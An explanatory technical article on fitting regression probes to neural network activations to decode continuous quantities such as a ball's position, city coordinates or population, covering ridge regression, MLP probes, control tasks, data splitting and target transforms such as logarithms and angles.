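# Regression probes for continuous world-state variables in neural networks

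## Reading a continuous quantity out of a neural network

A regression probe is a small statistical model that predicts a number from a neural network's activations, the values the network computes between its input and its output. The number describes something in the world or in a simulation, such as the position of a ball in a video, the speed of a car, the latitude of a city or the year a person died. Researchers fit probes because a network's output seldom contains such numbers. A language model outputs text, for example, and a video model outputs the next frame. If a probe can recover the number, the activations contain information about it, and researchers can then study where that information came from and what it does.

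### Activations and the basic procedure

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list of numbers computed at one layer for one input to the network is called an activation, and every probe takes activations as its input.

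The number of values in an activation varies widely between networks. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta whose activations contain between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. A language model computes a separate activation at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the experimenter has to choose which activations to use. Gurnee and Tegmark took those at the last token of each name. Activations in image networks can be much larger. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce a few million numbers per picture, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted their probes to a fixed random subset of them.

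The network's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model, and the comparison depends on the probe not changing the model. If the probe's errors also updated the network's weights, the network would learn to encode the quantity, and the probe would be measuring an effect of its own training.

Suppose that a camera films a ball rolling along a straight track marked from 0 to 100, and that a network has learned to predict the next frame of such films. Its training data contained pictures and no track marks. An experimenter wants to know whether the ball's position is available at the sixth layer. She runs 10,000 short films through the frozen network and saves one activation of 512 numbers for each, together with the ball's true position at that moment, which a sensor under the track has recorded. The true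 position is the target. She then takes 8,000 of the films and looks for 512 weights and a constant that turn activations into positions:

predicted position = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b

Here h₁ to h₅₁₂ are the numbers in the activation, and the fitting procedure chooses the w's and b to make the squared errors small, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). She then applies the fitted formula, unchanged, to the 2,000 films she set aside and compares its predictions with the sensor's readings. If the predictions are good, the position is linearly decodable at that layer, meaning that a weighted sum of activation coordinates predicts it on new data.

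Only performance on the films set aside can show whether the probe has found a pattern or memorised its examples. A linear probe with 512 weights can fit 512 examples perfectly, even if the targets are random numbers, provided that no activation in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Alain and Bengio raise the same concern about very wide layers, where a probe may have enough freedom to fit random labels, which would make its reading meaningless.

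How the experimenter splits the examples into training and test sets also matters. Neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by nearly repeating an answer it was trained on. The experimenter should therefore put each film entirely in one set. Gurnee and Tegmark took a similar precaution. They split their data on songs, films and books by creator, because some artists have many works in the set, and they kept all the buildings of a New York complex together. Choosing settings such as the strength of the penalty requires separate data, which must be taken from the training set.

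Fitting a separate probe at each depth shows where in the network the target becomes easy to read. For ResNet-50, another image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of probes trained to predict the picture's category fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last point they probed.

### State, observation and belief

In the ball example, the true state is two numbers, the ball's position and velocity, which together determine what it will do next. The observation is the camera's output, one frame at a time. The two differ even when the camera works perfectly and nothing blocks its view.

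A sharp still frame can show that the ball is at mark 35, but not how it is moving. The picture would be identical if the ball were rolling right at 5 marks per frame, rolling left at the same speed, or standing still. If the previous frame shows the ball at 30, subtracting the two positions gives a velocity of 5 marks per frame to the right. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning* (2019) gives the example of the Atari game Pong, where one image shows the ball's location but not its trajectory or speed. The two standard remedies are to feed the network several recent frames together, as the early Atari-playing networks did with the last four, or to feed it one frame at a time and give it a memory that carries over between frames. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), a network of the second kind played a version of Pong with a flickering screen. Its image-processing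 layers received single frames and could not detect velocity, so the memory layer above them had to compensate. A probe could therefore find velocity only at a point in the network that information from more than one frame has reached.

A probe can sometimes predict velocity from a single frame, even though the frame contains no motion. Suppose that every film begins with a launch from the left end of the track and that friction slows the ball down. A ball near mark 90 will then nearly always be slow, so a probe can use this correlation in the data set to predict velocity much better than by guessing the average. The experimenter can prevent this by launching balls from both ends at many speeds, so that position no longer predicts velocity.

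Suppose a screen now hides the track between marks 40 and 60. While the ball is behind it, the observation contains no ball, but an observer who has watched the earlier frames can still narrow down its position. If the ball disappeared at mark 40, and the earlier frames, which are slightly blurred, put its speed between 4 and 6 marks per frame, then three frames later it must be between marks 52 and 58. These possibilities, with a probability for each, form the belief, which is the probability distribution over the true state given everything observed so far. This distribution follows from the observations and the rules by which the ball moves, and the term does not imply that anything has opinions. It comes from research on planning under incomplete information, of which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a widely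 used account. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller note that computing or even writing down a full belief becomes intractable for large problems, so practical systems use approximations.

A probe can miss the ball's true position even when the network tracks the ball as well as the observations permit. If the ball is hidden and every speed between 4 and 6 is equally likely, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is mark 55. The ball may be at 57, in which case a probe that reads out this guess would miss by 2 marks without any fault in the network or the probe. If the ball were visible, the same error would need another explanation.

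### How a number differs from a category

Much of the earlier work on probes concerned categories. In a well-known example, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from records of games, then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. These three labels have no order, a prediction is either right or wrong, and swapping the names "black" and "white" throughout doesn't change the task.

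Position on the track is a different kind of target because its errors vary in size. If the ball is at 60, a prediction of 62 is good and a prediction of 15 is bad, though neither is exactly right. A score that only counted exact matches would ignore this difference. Order also matters. A probe that places every ball 10 marks too far to the right still ranks the balls correctly, and a researcher may want to know that the error is a constant shift. Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier evidence for linear encoding in networks was almost always about binary or categorical features, which left open whether a continuous quantity such as latitude would also be encoded linearly.

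A target written in digits is not necessarily a quantity. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) tried to predict hundreds of recorded facts about countries from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word appears. They predicted telephone calling codes well, but on ISO's numeric country codes they did worse than a baseline that always predicted the average. Calling codes follow geography, with those beginning with 2 mostly in Africa and those beginning with 4 in western and northern Europe. ISO codes run roughly in alphabetical order, so countries with neighbouring codes may have nothing else in common.

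The experimenter then has to choose the units and coordinates. Switching from track marks to millimetres makes little difference, because the fitted weights can absorb the conversion. The choice of reference point matters more if the camera moves, because the ball's distance from the left end of the track and its distance from the edge of the camera's view are then different targets. The same error can also be more serious in some places than in others. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a 500-kilometre error is far more serious for a city on the American East Coast than for one in Siberia. For individual predictions, they often report an alternative measure, the fraction of all places in the data whose predicted locations are closer to the city's true location than the city's own predicted location is.

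### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists were reading positions out of nerve cells well before anyone did so with artificial networks. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported in 1971 that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular location. In *Dynamics of the hippocampal ensemble code for space* (1993), Wilson and McNaughton recorded between 73 and 148 cells at once and used them to predict the rats' movements. They compared the firing rates over one second with the average rates at each place and picked the closest match. In *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction* (1998), Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues treated this as one case of the general task of estimating physical variables from brain activity, which was already commonly called "decoding".

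Work on recovering locations from text begins with Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), who, in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, computed from newspaper articles how similar the contexts of 50 American cities were and arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. With text from the *Wall Street Journal*, one axis of the plane correlated with longitude at 0.61 and the other with latitude at 0.32. Because the method used no coordinates, its output did not identify which axis was latitude and which was longitude, or whether north and south were reversed, as Gatti et al. (2022) observe in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a supervised model on the true latitudes and longitudes of some cities and tested it on others. The distances between its predicted locations correlated with the real distances at 0.88. A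 year later Alain and Bengio gave the probe its name and applied it layer by layer to deep image networks, with categories as targets. Gurnee and Tegmark combined these approaches by fitting linear probes for coordinates and dates to the activations of large language models, with considerable success. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes how probes went from diagnosing what information a layer makes available to serving as evidence for a much stronger claim about what a model "represents".

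### Decoding, form and use

That bigger claim is troublesome partly because it conflates three questions: whether a probe can decode the value, in what form the network encodes it, and whether the network uses it.

A good score on held-out films shows that this kind of probe can decode the value from the layer, for that range of films. It does not measure how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio stress that a layer can never hold more information about the input than the layer before it, yet their probes did better at deeper layers because the information had become easier to read. A good score also does not show that training put the information there. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A poor score is even weaker evidence, because the value may be present in a form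 that the probe cannot read.

The form of the encoding is harder to determine. The ball network might contain only ten separate detectors, one for each stretch of ten marks. A linear probe could then give the first detector a weight of 5, the second 15, and so on up to 95, and every prediction would fall within 5 marks of the truth. With balls spread evenly along the track, the probe would explain 99% of the variation in position. But the network would represent only ten unrelated categories, and the probe would have learned their order and spacing from the true positions used in training. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility about their own results, noting that a probe could assemble a reasonably accurate world map from features that indicate only which country a place is in. An encoding can also be simpler than it first appears, as in the Othello network. Linear probes did badly when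 the labels were "black" and "white", but Nanda and colleagues later found that they work well when the labels are "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent".

A probe's score on held-out data cannot show whether the network uses the value. Gurnee and Tegmark make this point when they introduce their probes, and Barenholtz repeats it. The network may compute the value as a by-product and never use it. To find out, the experimenter has to intervene. She can take a film with the ball at 30, alter the sixth-layer activation until the probe gives 70, run the remaining layers, and look at the frame the network predicts. If the ball now appears near 70 and the rest of the picture is intact, the later layers depend on what the probe was reading. If the ball stays near 30, the probe may have found a by-product, or the alteration may have missed the part of the activation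 that the later layers read.

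## Fitting the probe: ridge regression, nonlinear probes and control comparisons

Ridge regression is the usual way to fit a linear probe, and Gurnee and Tegmark used it throughout. Once the experimenter has set the strength of the penalty, an exact formula gives the best weights.

### The ridge solution

The saved activations form a table A, with one row per film and one column per activation coordinate. In the ball experiment it has 8,000 rows and 512 columns. Y is the column of 8,000 true positions, and W is the column of 512 weights to find. (If the target has two parts, such as latitude and longitude, Y and W have two columns each, and the same formula fits both.) Before fitting, the experimenter subtracts from each column of A its own average, and from Y the average position. AW is then the list of predictions, measured from the average position, and ridge regression minimises

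‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of the squares of all the entries, so the first term is the total squared error and the second is the penalty. The number λ, which is zero or larger, sets how much the penalty counts.

At the minimum, the derivative of this sum with respect to every weight is zero. The first term has the derivative −2Aᵀ(Y − AW), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and the penalty has the derivative 2λW. Setting their sum to zero and collecting the terms that contain W gives

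(AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, and therefore W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

AᵀY contains 512 numbers, one for each coordinate, which measure how strongly that coordinate rises and falls with the ball's position. AᵀA is a 512 by 512 table that measures how the coordinates vary with each other. The formula includes it because two coordinates with the same information have to share the weight. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. Without the λI term, the inverse does not exist if there are more coordinates than films, or if one coordinate is an exact weighted sum of others, because infinitely many sets of weights then fit equally well. With any λ above zero, the inverse exists.

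The intercept b is calculated last, as the average position minus the prediction that the weights alone give for the average activation. The penalty leaves out b because penalizing it would pull predictions towards mark 0, and the result would then depend on which end of the track the marks start from.

An example with four films and two coordinates illustrates the penalty. Suppose the balls are at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Subtracting the average of 50 gives −30, −10, 10 and 30. The first coordinate, also centred, is −2, −2, 2, 2, and the second is −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5. AᵀA then has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and AᵀY has entries 160 and 20. The weights are w₁ = 160/(16 + λ) and w₂ = 20/(1 + λ).

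| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Predictions for balls at 20, 40, 60, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 10 | 26.2, 36.2, 63.8, 73.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 32, 36, 64, 68 |
| 16 | 5 | 1.2 | 39.4, 40.6, 59.4, 60.6 |

With λ = 4, the original weights of 10 and 20 give no error but a penalty of 4 × (100 + 400) = 2,000. Weights of 8 and 4 give a squared error of 320 and a penalty of 320, for a total of 640. The second weight shrinks far more than the first because its coordinate varies less and so needs a large weight to have much effect. Such a large weight is risky because, if noise moves the second coordinate by 0.5, a weight of 20 moves the prediction by 10 marks, while a weight of 4 moves it by only 2.

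Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the probe's training set. For each candidate λ, this method leaves out each example in turn, fits the probe to the rest, and predicts the missing target. It then selects the λ with the smallest total squared error. Ridge regression doesn't need 8,000 refits for this, because the error on a left-out example equals its ordinary error in the full fit divided by 1 minus its leverage, which measures how much the example's target affects its own prediction. In the table above, the method would choose λ = 0 because the four positions follow the linear formula exactly. Real activations contain noise, so some penalty usually helps.

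A λ that penalizes one network's probe heavily can have a negligible effect on another's, because λ is added to AᵀA, whose entries grow with the number of examples and with the square of the activations' scale. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026), a study of networks trained on satellite images, fixes λ at 10,000 for all networks in one comparison and tunes it for each training method in another. The fixed value may suit some of the networks better than others.

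### Memorisation and the scale of the inputs

A probe can memorise more when it has fewer training examples per weight. Suppose the experimenter has 600 films for her 512 weights and assigns the positions to the films at random. A fit without a penalty will explain about 85% of the variation in the training positions. On new films, its squared error will be about seven times as large as the error from always guessing the average, if the activations are roughly normally distributed. With 8,000 films, the same probe explains only about 6% of the variation in the random training positions, and its squared error on new films is about 7% larger than from guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted up to 8,192 weights per coordinate to data sets of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names, and acknowledge that this leaves room for substantial memorisation.

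Rescaling the activations changes the penalty's effect, although without a penalty, standardisation leaves a linear probe's predictions unchanged. Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have the same variance. In the four-film example, both coordinates then take only the values −1 and 1. With λ = 4, both weights are half their unpenalised values, and the predictions are 35, 45, 55 and 65. These are too close to the average but evenly spaced, unlike the unstandardised fit's predictions of 32, 36, 64 and 68.

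Standardisation helps when a low-variance coordinate encodes the target, but it hurts when the low-variance coordinates contain only noise, because it magnifies that noise. The means and standard deviations should come from the training films alone, so that the test films don't influence the fit. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, standardised every coordinate. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, divided all of a network's coordinates by the same number, which keeps their relative sizes.

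Projecting the activations onto their principal components reduces the number of weights a probe has to fit. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Keeping the 20 largest components means fitting 20 weights instead of 512. Projection keeps the large components unchanged and drops the rest, whereas ridge regression shrinks them all gradually, multiplying the weight of a component with total squared variation s by s/(s + λ). Gurnee and Tegmark used projection to cut the number of weights in their probes by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They needed more than a few components because the first several mostly separated kinds of names, such as cities from landmarks, rather than locations.

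A target can also be entirely in the deleted components. Hu and colleagues prove this by constructing an activation in which most coordinates have variance 1 and are unrelated to the state, while the rest contain the state multiplied by a small number α. A linear probe with weights of 1/α recovers the state perfectly, however small α is. If α is 0.01, the weights are 100. A ridge penalty discourages weights that large, and projecting onto the largest components removes the coordinates that contain the state. So a poor score after projection shows only that the target is missing from the directions of greatest variation.

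### Nonlinear probes

Some encodings are beyond any weighted sum, and researchers look for them with small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks with one or two hidden layers. Gurnee and Tegmark used one of the form

prediction = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The nonlinear probe computes 256 weighted sums of the activation h, replaces the negative results with zero (the ReLU function), and takes a weighted sum of what remains. Because the activation has 8,192 numbers, the first weight matrix, W₁, has about 2.1 million weights. No formula gives the best weights, so training starts from random ones and improves them in many small steps. The result therefore depends on the step size and on when training stops.

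The difference between the linear probe's score and the MLP's is evidence about the form of the encoding. Most studies measure it in R², which is one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than predicting the mean scores below 0. In a controlled test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took the five numbers that describe a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it and passed them through a fixed, invertible nonlinear transformation. An MLP still recovered the original numbers with an R² of 1, while a linear probe did badly. The transformation lost no information, so the gap reflected only the format. Gaps in trained networks can be just as wide. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found a layer in a model of the Atari game Breakout where an MLP predicted the ball's horizontal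 position with an R² of 0.91 and a linear probe scored −0.27.

An MLP probe's success is weaker evidence about the network than a linear probe's, because the MLP may do some of the computation itself. Suppose a layer encodes the ball's position and velocity linearly. An MLP could learn to predict when the ball will reach the end of the track, which requires dividing distance by speed, even if the network never performs that division. MLPs are better suited to supporting claims that a layer has lost information. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) used them to argue that the upper levels of a layered world model discard a simulated ant's leg pose and keep its location. A linear probe's failure could not have supported that claim, because the pose might still be encoded nonlinearly.

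A small gap between linear and nonlinear probes is easier to overinterpret than a large one. For places around the world, Gurnee and Tegmark obtained an R² of 0.911 with a linear probe and 0.926 with an MLP on the largest Llama-2 model. They conclude that location is represented linearly, "or at the very least" linearly decodable. These results support only the weaker claim, since a layer with ten separate detectors for ten stretches of track would also produce almost no gap, because a linear probe can already recover all the position information in it.

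An MLP probe can also score lower than a linear one. Hu and colleagues fitted both to the same activations from four world models on five simulated tasks, and the MLP had the lower average R² in all twenty combinations. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, for example, DINO-WM's average was 0.87 with ridge regression and 0.69 with the MLP. The MLP was flexible enough to match the linear probe, since a pair of ReLU units can reproduce any weighted sum exactly (one passes its positive values and the other its negative values). It scored lower because of the optimisation: ridge regression reaches its minimum in one calculation, while the MLP had only 30 passes through the data. Hu and colleagues therefore compare MLP scores only with other MLP scores.

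An MLP probe can score below ridge regression on held-out data because of overfitting as well as undertraining, and comparing their training scores usually shows which. The MLP is undertrained if it also does worse on the training data, and has overfit if it does better there. Readers cannot tell which happened if an experimenter reports only the MLP's held-out score.

### Holding out whole episodes

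The rule that each film belongs entirely in one set also applies to simulations, whose data come in episodes (unbroken runs from start to end). If the experimenter instead saves every frame and assigns 80% of frames at random to the training set, a frame in the middle of a film has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in that set. If the position changes by 5 marks per frame, that neighbour's position is within 5 marks of the right answer.

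The probe can then score well without learning to read position in general. For example, a reflection on the lens may affect the activations throughout one film, and the ball in that film may stay between marks 30 and 40. A probe with enough weights can associate the reflection with mark 35 and do well on the frames of that film left out of training. This association doesn't help on a new film with a different reflection, so testing on whole held-out episodes exposes it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider split their data by episode, training on 80% of 1,000 simulated 100-step episodes and testing on the rest.

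The experimenter must use the same grouping whenever she holds out data. Leave-one-out cross-validation on single frames favors a λ that is too small, because the frames on either side of the missing one stay in the training set. She should instead leave out one film or a group of films at a time. She should also judge a score's precision by the number of films, not frames, since 100 frames of one slow ball carry little more information than a few. Some studies of language models hold out an entire country or century, which is a stricter test because it checks whether the probe extends to a range of values absent from its training data.

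### Shuffled targets, raw inputs and untrained networks

A good held-out score still has several possible explanations, and different comparisons remove different ones.

To test the procedure, the experimenter shuffles the targets, randomly reassigning the recorded positions to the films, and repeats the entire analysis. The held-out R² should be about zero or lower. If it is clearly positive, information is leaking from the test set into the training set, or the experimenter is picking the best of many noisy scores. The training score may still be high. In *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which probes an image generator for categories, the probes fit shuffled labels on the training set but stay at the chance baseline on held-out data.

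If the experimenter re-tunes the penalty λ on the shuffled targets, cross-validation will tend to select a very large value, and the probe will predict roughly the average target for every input. The control then can't be used to measure how much the real probe could have memorised. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by reusing the real probe's penalty for the control.

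Shuffling single frames also destroys patterns that have nothing to do with the network. For example, if every ball starts at the left end, the frame number alone predicts position fairly well. Exchanging whole trajectories instead, so that film A receives all of film B's positions in order, lets the control probe still use the frame number. Only the real probe's margin above this control is evidence that it reads the particular ball's position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses probes to track discrete states through sequences. Its control probes, trained on exchanged trajectories, score no better than the place in the sequence allows, and most of its real probes are close to perfect.

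The term "shuffled-target control" has more than one meaning. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained theirs on the simulator's few true state variables rather than the network's activations, then expressed every probe's error as a percentage of the control's error. This makes errors comparable across quantities with different units, but it does not measure how well a probe could memorise shuffled targets from hundreds of activation coordinates.

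Fitting the same probe to the raw input shows whether the network made the target easier to read. It may not have done so for the visible ball. If a white ball of constant size rolls against a black background, a linear probe can recover its position by weighting each pixel by the track mark beneath it and adding the results. A high score at the sixth layer would then show only that the network had preserved information that was already easy to read from the pixels. In Zhang's Breakout data, a probe on raw pixels predicted the position of the player's paddle with an R² of 0.9989, and using the better of the two world models raised this only to 1.0000.

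The ball in Breakout looks like the opposite case, since raw pixels scored −1.31 and the two models 0.85 and 0.81. The size of that gap should be treated with caution, because a score of −1.31 points to overfitting. A ridge probe with a strong enough penalty predicts close to the average and scores about 0, but Zhang kept the penalty at 1 throughout. The network with random weights scored −1.14 even for the paddle. Controls need to be fitted as carefully as the probes they test, because a badly fitted control makes the network look better than it should.

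Probing an untrained network with the same layers and random weights separates the effect of training from the effect of architecture. Random layers can make a target easier to read, as they did in Alain and Bengio's digit network. If a probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its accuracy cannot be attributed to training. For text, a static embedding, which is one fixed vector per word learned from text statistics, is a baseline similar to raw pixels for images.

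### Control tasks

With ordinary shuffling, memorised answers don't help on new examples, so the held-out score cannot show how much a probe relies on memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task on which memorisation does help. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe that does this will score well on the test sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

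Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but could memorise far more. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced real accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was then the popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

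Selectivity also distinguished networks with nearly equal accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer fed with the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on word identity. The untrained layer was still fairly selective because its inputs already contained the property. This is a reason for caution about treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, does.

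Two later papers dispute the control task's design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language because it gives each word a single random tag, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task and would therefore rank as the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. This doubt is reasonable because activations contain word identity, and a layer that preserves it well will raise any probe's control score.

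Continuous targets need a further adaptation of the control. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) predicted coordinates of cities and countries from language models and compared each probe with ten others trained on randomly permuted coordinates. Their score was one minus the ratio of the real probe's error to the average control error. For cities, a linear probe on the larger BERT model scored 0.555, meaning its error was just under half the control average, although the probes in the study still missed by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average. The score is easy to compare across models, but the control is closer to a shuffled-target control than to Hewitt and Liang's. Training on permuted coordinates gives the probe no information about cities outside the training set, so the control error reflects uninformed guessing rather than memorisation.

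Keeping the original idea requires items that recur in both training and test data with the same random target. With place names, the experimenter could put each city into several sentences, give it one random location, and divide the sentences between the two sets. With the ball, she could divide the track into ten stretches and shuffle their midpoints (5, 15, and so on up to 95) among them, so that every ball between 30 and 40 might have the target 85. If the layer contains ten separate detectors, one for each stretch, a linear probe reaches an R² of 1 on this scrambled track, against 0.99 on the real positions. The probe finds the real order no easier to learn than a random one, so it must have taken that order from its training targets. If the layer instead encodes position along a single direction, a linear probe can fit the real track but averages an R² of only about 0.11 over many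 scrambled ones. A large MLP could learn both tracks from that single direction, so its good score on the real one would be little evidence of how the layer arranges positions.

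## Preparing the target: scale, logarithms, angles and coordinate frames

Recording the ball's position in millimetres instead of track marks doesn't change R² for a linear probe with one target. If the marks are 10 millimetres apart, the conversion multiplies every entry of Y by 10. At the same λ, the ridge solution (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY then gives weights 10 times as large, so the predictions and errors also grow tenfold. The probe's squared error and the squared error of always guessing the average both grow by a factor of 100, so R², which depends only on their ratio, stays the same. Leave-one-out cross-validation also picks the same λ, because the error grows by the same factor at every λ.

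### Several targets at once

The ridge formula treats several targets separately. If Y has one column for position and one for velocity, each column of weights depends only on its own column of Y. The targets start to interact when the experimenter picks one λ for both by adding up their squared errors. Suppose positions lie evenly between 0 and 100 and velocities evenly between −5 and 5 marks per frame. Their variances are then about 833 and 8.3. The scores in this table are invented:

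| λ | Position R² | Velocity R² | Summed error, original units | Summed error, z-scored targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 46.7 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 52.5 | 0.36 |

In the original units, the sum is best at λ = 10, which raises R² by 0.01 for position but lowers it by 0.30 for velocity. The usual remedy is to z-score the targets, like the activations, so that each has a variance of 1, and then convert the predictions back to the original units. With z-scored targets, the sum is best at λ = 1,000. Choosing a separate λ for each target also solves the problem.

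Scale matters more for a multilayer probe that predicts several targets at once, because the targets share its hidden units. In the ball example, explaining one more percent of the variation in position lowers the summed loss by 8.3, as much as explaining all the variation in velocity. Training therefore improves position first and, if stopped early, may leave velocity barely fitted. A low velocity score would then reflect the choice of units. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict 27 numbers describing a simulated ant's body. They z-scored these targets and weighted them equally in the reported error. They also normalised the commands when training a world model on robot videos, because the gripper command was 10 to 100 times as large as the arm commands and would otherwise have dominated the average loss.

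Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a separate probe for each variable and left the targets in physical units. Separate probes prevent one target from dominating a shared loss, but units can still affect an MLP with a single target. If the target is scaled up tenfold, a linear probe's squared error and L2 weight penalty both grow a hundredfold, so their balance stays the same. An MLP with one hidden layer can scale its outputs tenfold by multiplying the weights in each of its two layers by √10. Its penalty then grows only tenfold while its squared error grows a hundredfold, which weakens the penalty relative to the error. Larger targets can also slow training, because the probe's outputs start near zero and must grow further.

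Z-scoring can be a mistake when the targets share a unit. Suppose a robot moves around a corridor 50 metres long and 2 metres wide. After z-scoring, an error of 10 centimetres across the corridor counts as much as one of 2.5 metres along it. An experimenter who cares about the distance between predicted and true positions should keep both coordinates in metres. Averaging R² over several targets involves a similar choice.

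### Logarithms

Taking the logarithm of a target changes the relative sizes of errors, unlike changing its units. City populations, for example, range from thousands to tens of millions. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, an error of 0.3 means the prediction is off by a factor of about 2, whatever the size of the city. Predicting 200,000 for a city of 100,000 therefore gives the same error as predicting 20 million for a city of 10 million. On the original scale, the second prediction's squared error is 10,000 times as large.

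R² can therefore rank two probes in opposite orders on the two scales, as in this invented example:

| True population | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 10 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| **R² on population** | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| **R² on log population** | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Probe A has an R² of 0.99 on population even though it cannot distinguish a small town from a city of a million, because the largest city alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in population. R² on population mostly measures how well a probe predicts the giant cities, whereas R² on log population measures how well it predicts relative sizes across the whole range. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports the scale.

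The logarithm also changes what a linear probe tests. If a layer encodes a city's order of magnitude along one direction, a weighted sum of activations can recover the log population but not the population itself, which grows exponentially along that direction. The base does not affect R², because changing it only multiplies the target by a constant. It does affect how to read an error, since an error of 0.3 is a factor of about 1.35 in natural logarithms and about 2 in base 10.

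Predictions of a logarithm tend to be too low on average when converted back to the original scale. Suppose that, given the activations, a population is equally likely to be 100,000 or 10 million. The best prediction of its base-10 logarithm is 6, which converts to 1 million, while the best prediction of the population itself is 5.05 million. Logarithms also exist only for positive numbers, so they don't suit a velocity that is negative when the ball rolls left.

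### Angles

A direction of 359° is 2° away from 1°, but as numbers they differ by 358. If a layer's activations leave the two equally likely, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 180°, which is nearly opposite to both. The jump from 360 back to 0 is a problem even when the activations encode the direction precisely. If they change smoothly as a ball's direction turns through a full circle, any weighted sum of them also changes smoothly and cannot reproduce the jump.

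The standard solution is to replace the angle θ with two targets, cos θ and sin θ, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. The directions 359° and 1° become (0.9998, −0.0175) and (0.9998, 0.0175), and the point halfway between them lies in the direction 0°. The experimenter recovers an angle from the two predictions with the function atan2, which takes the sine and cosine separately. An ordinary arctangent takes only their ratio, which is the same for 45° and 225°.

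The experimenter should also measure errors the shorter way around the circle. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this for the angles of simulated poles. They fitted separate probes for the sine and cosine, combined the predictions with atan2, and treated their shuffled-target control the same way. Using a different error measure for the control would have distorted the comparison, since random guesses are off by an average of 90° measured the shorter way and 120° by plain subtraction.

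The predicted sine and cosine need not lie on the unit circle. A ridge penalty pulls them towards its centre, but this doesn't change the angle if both shrink by the same proportion. A probe that halves both coordinates still recovers every angle exactly, although its R² on the sine and cosine is only 0.75. If the penalty halves only the cosine, a true angle of 45° is decoded as 63°. When a predicted point is very close to the centre, its angle is almost arbitrary, so a careful experimenter will check for such cases.

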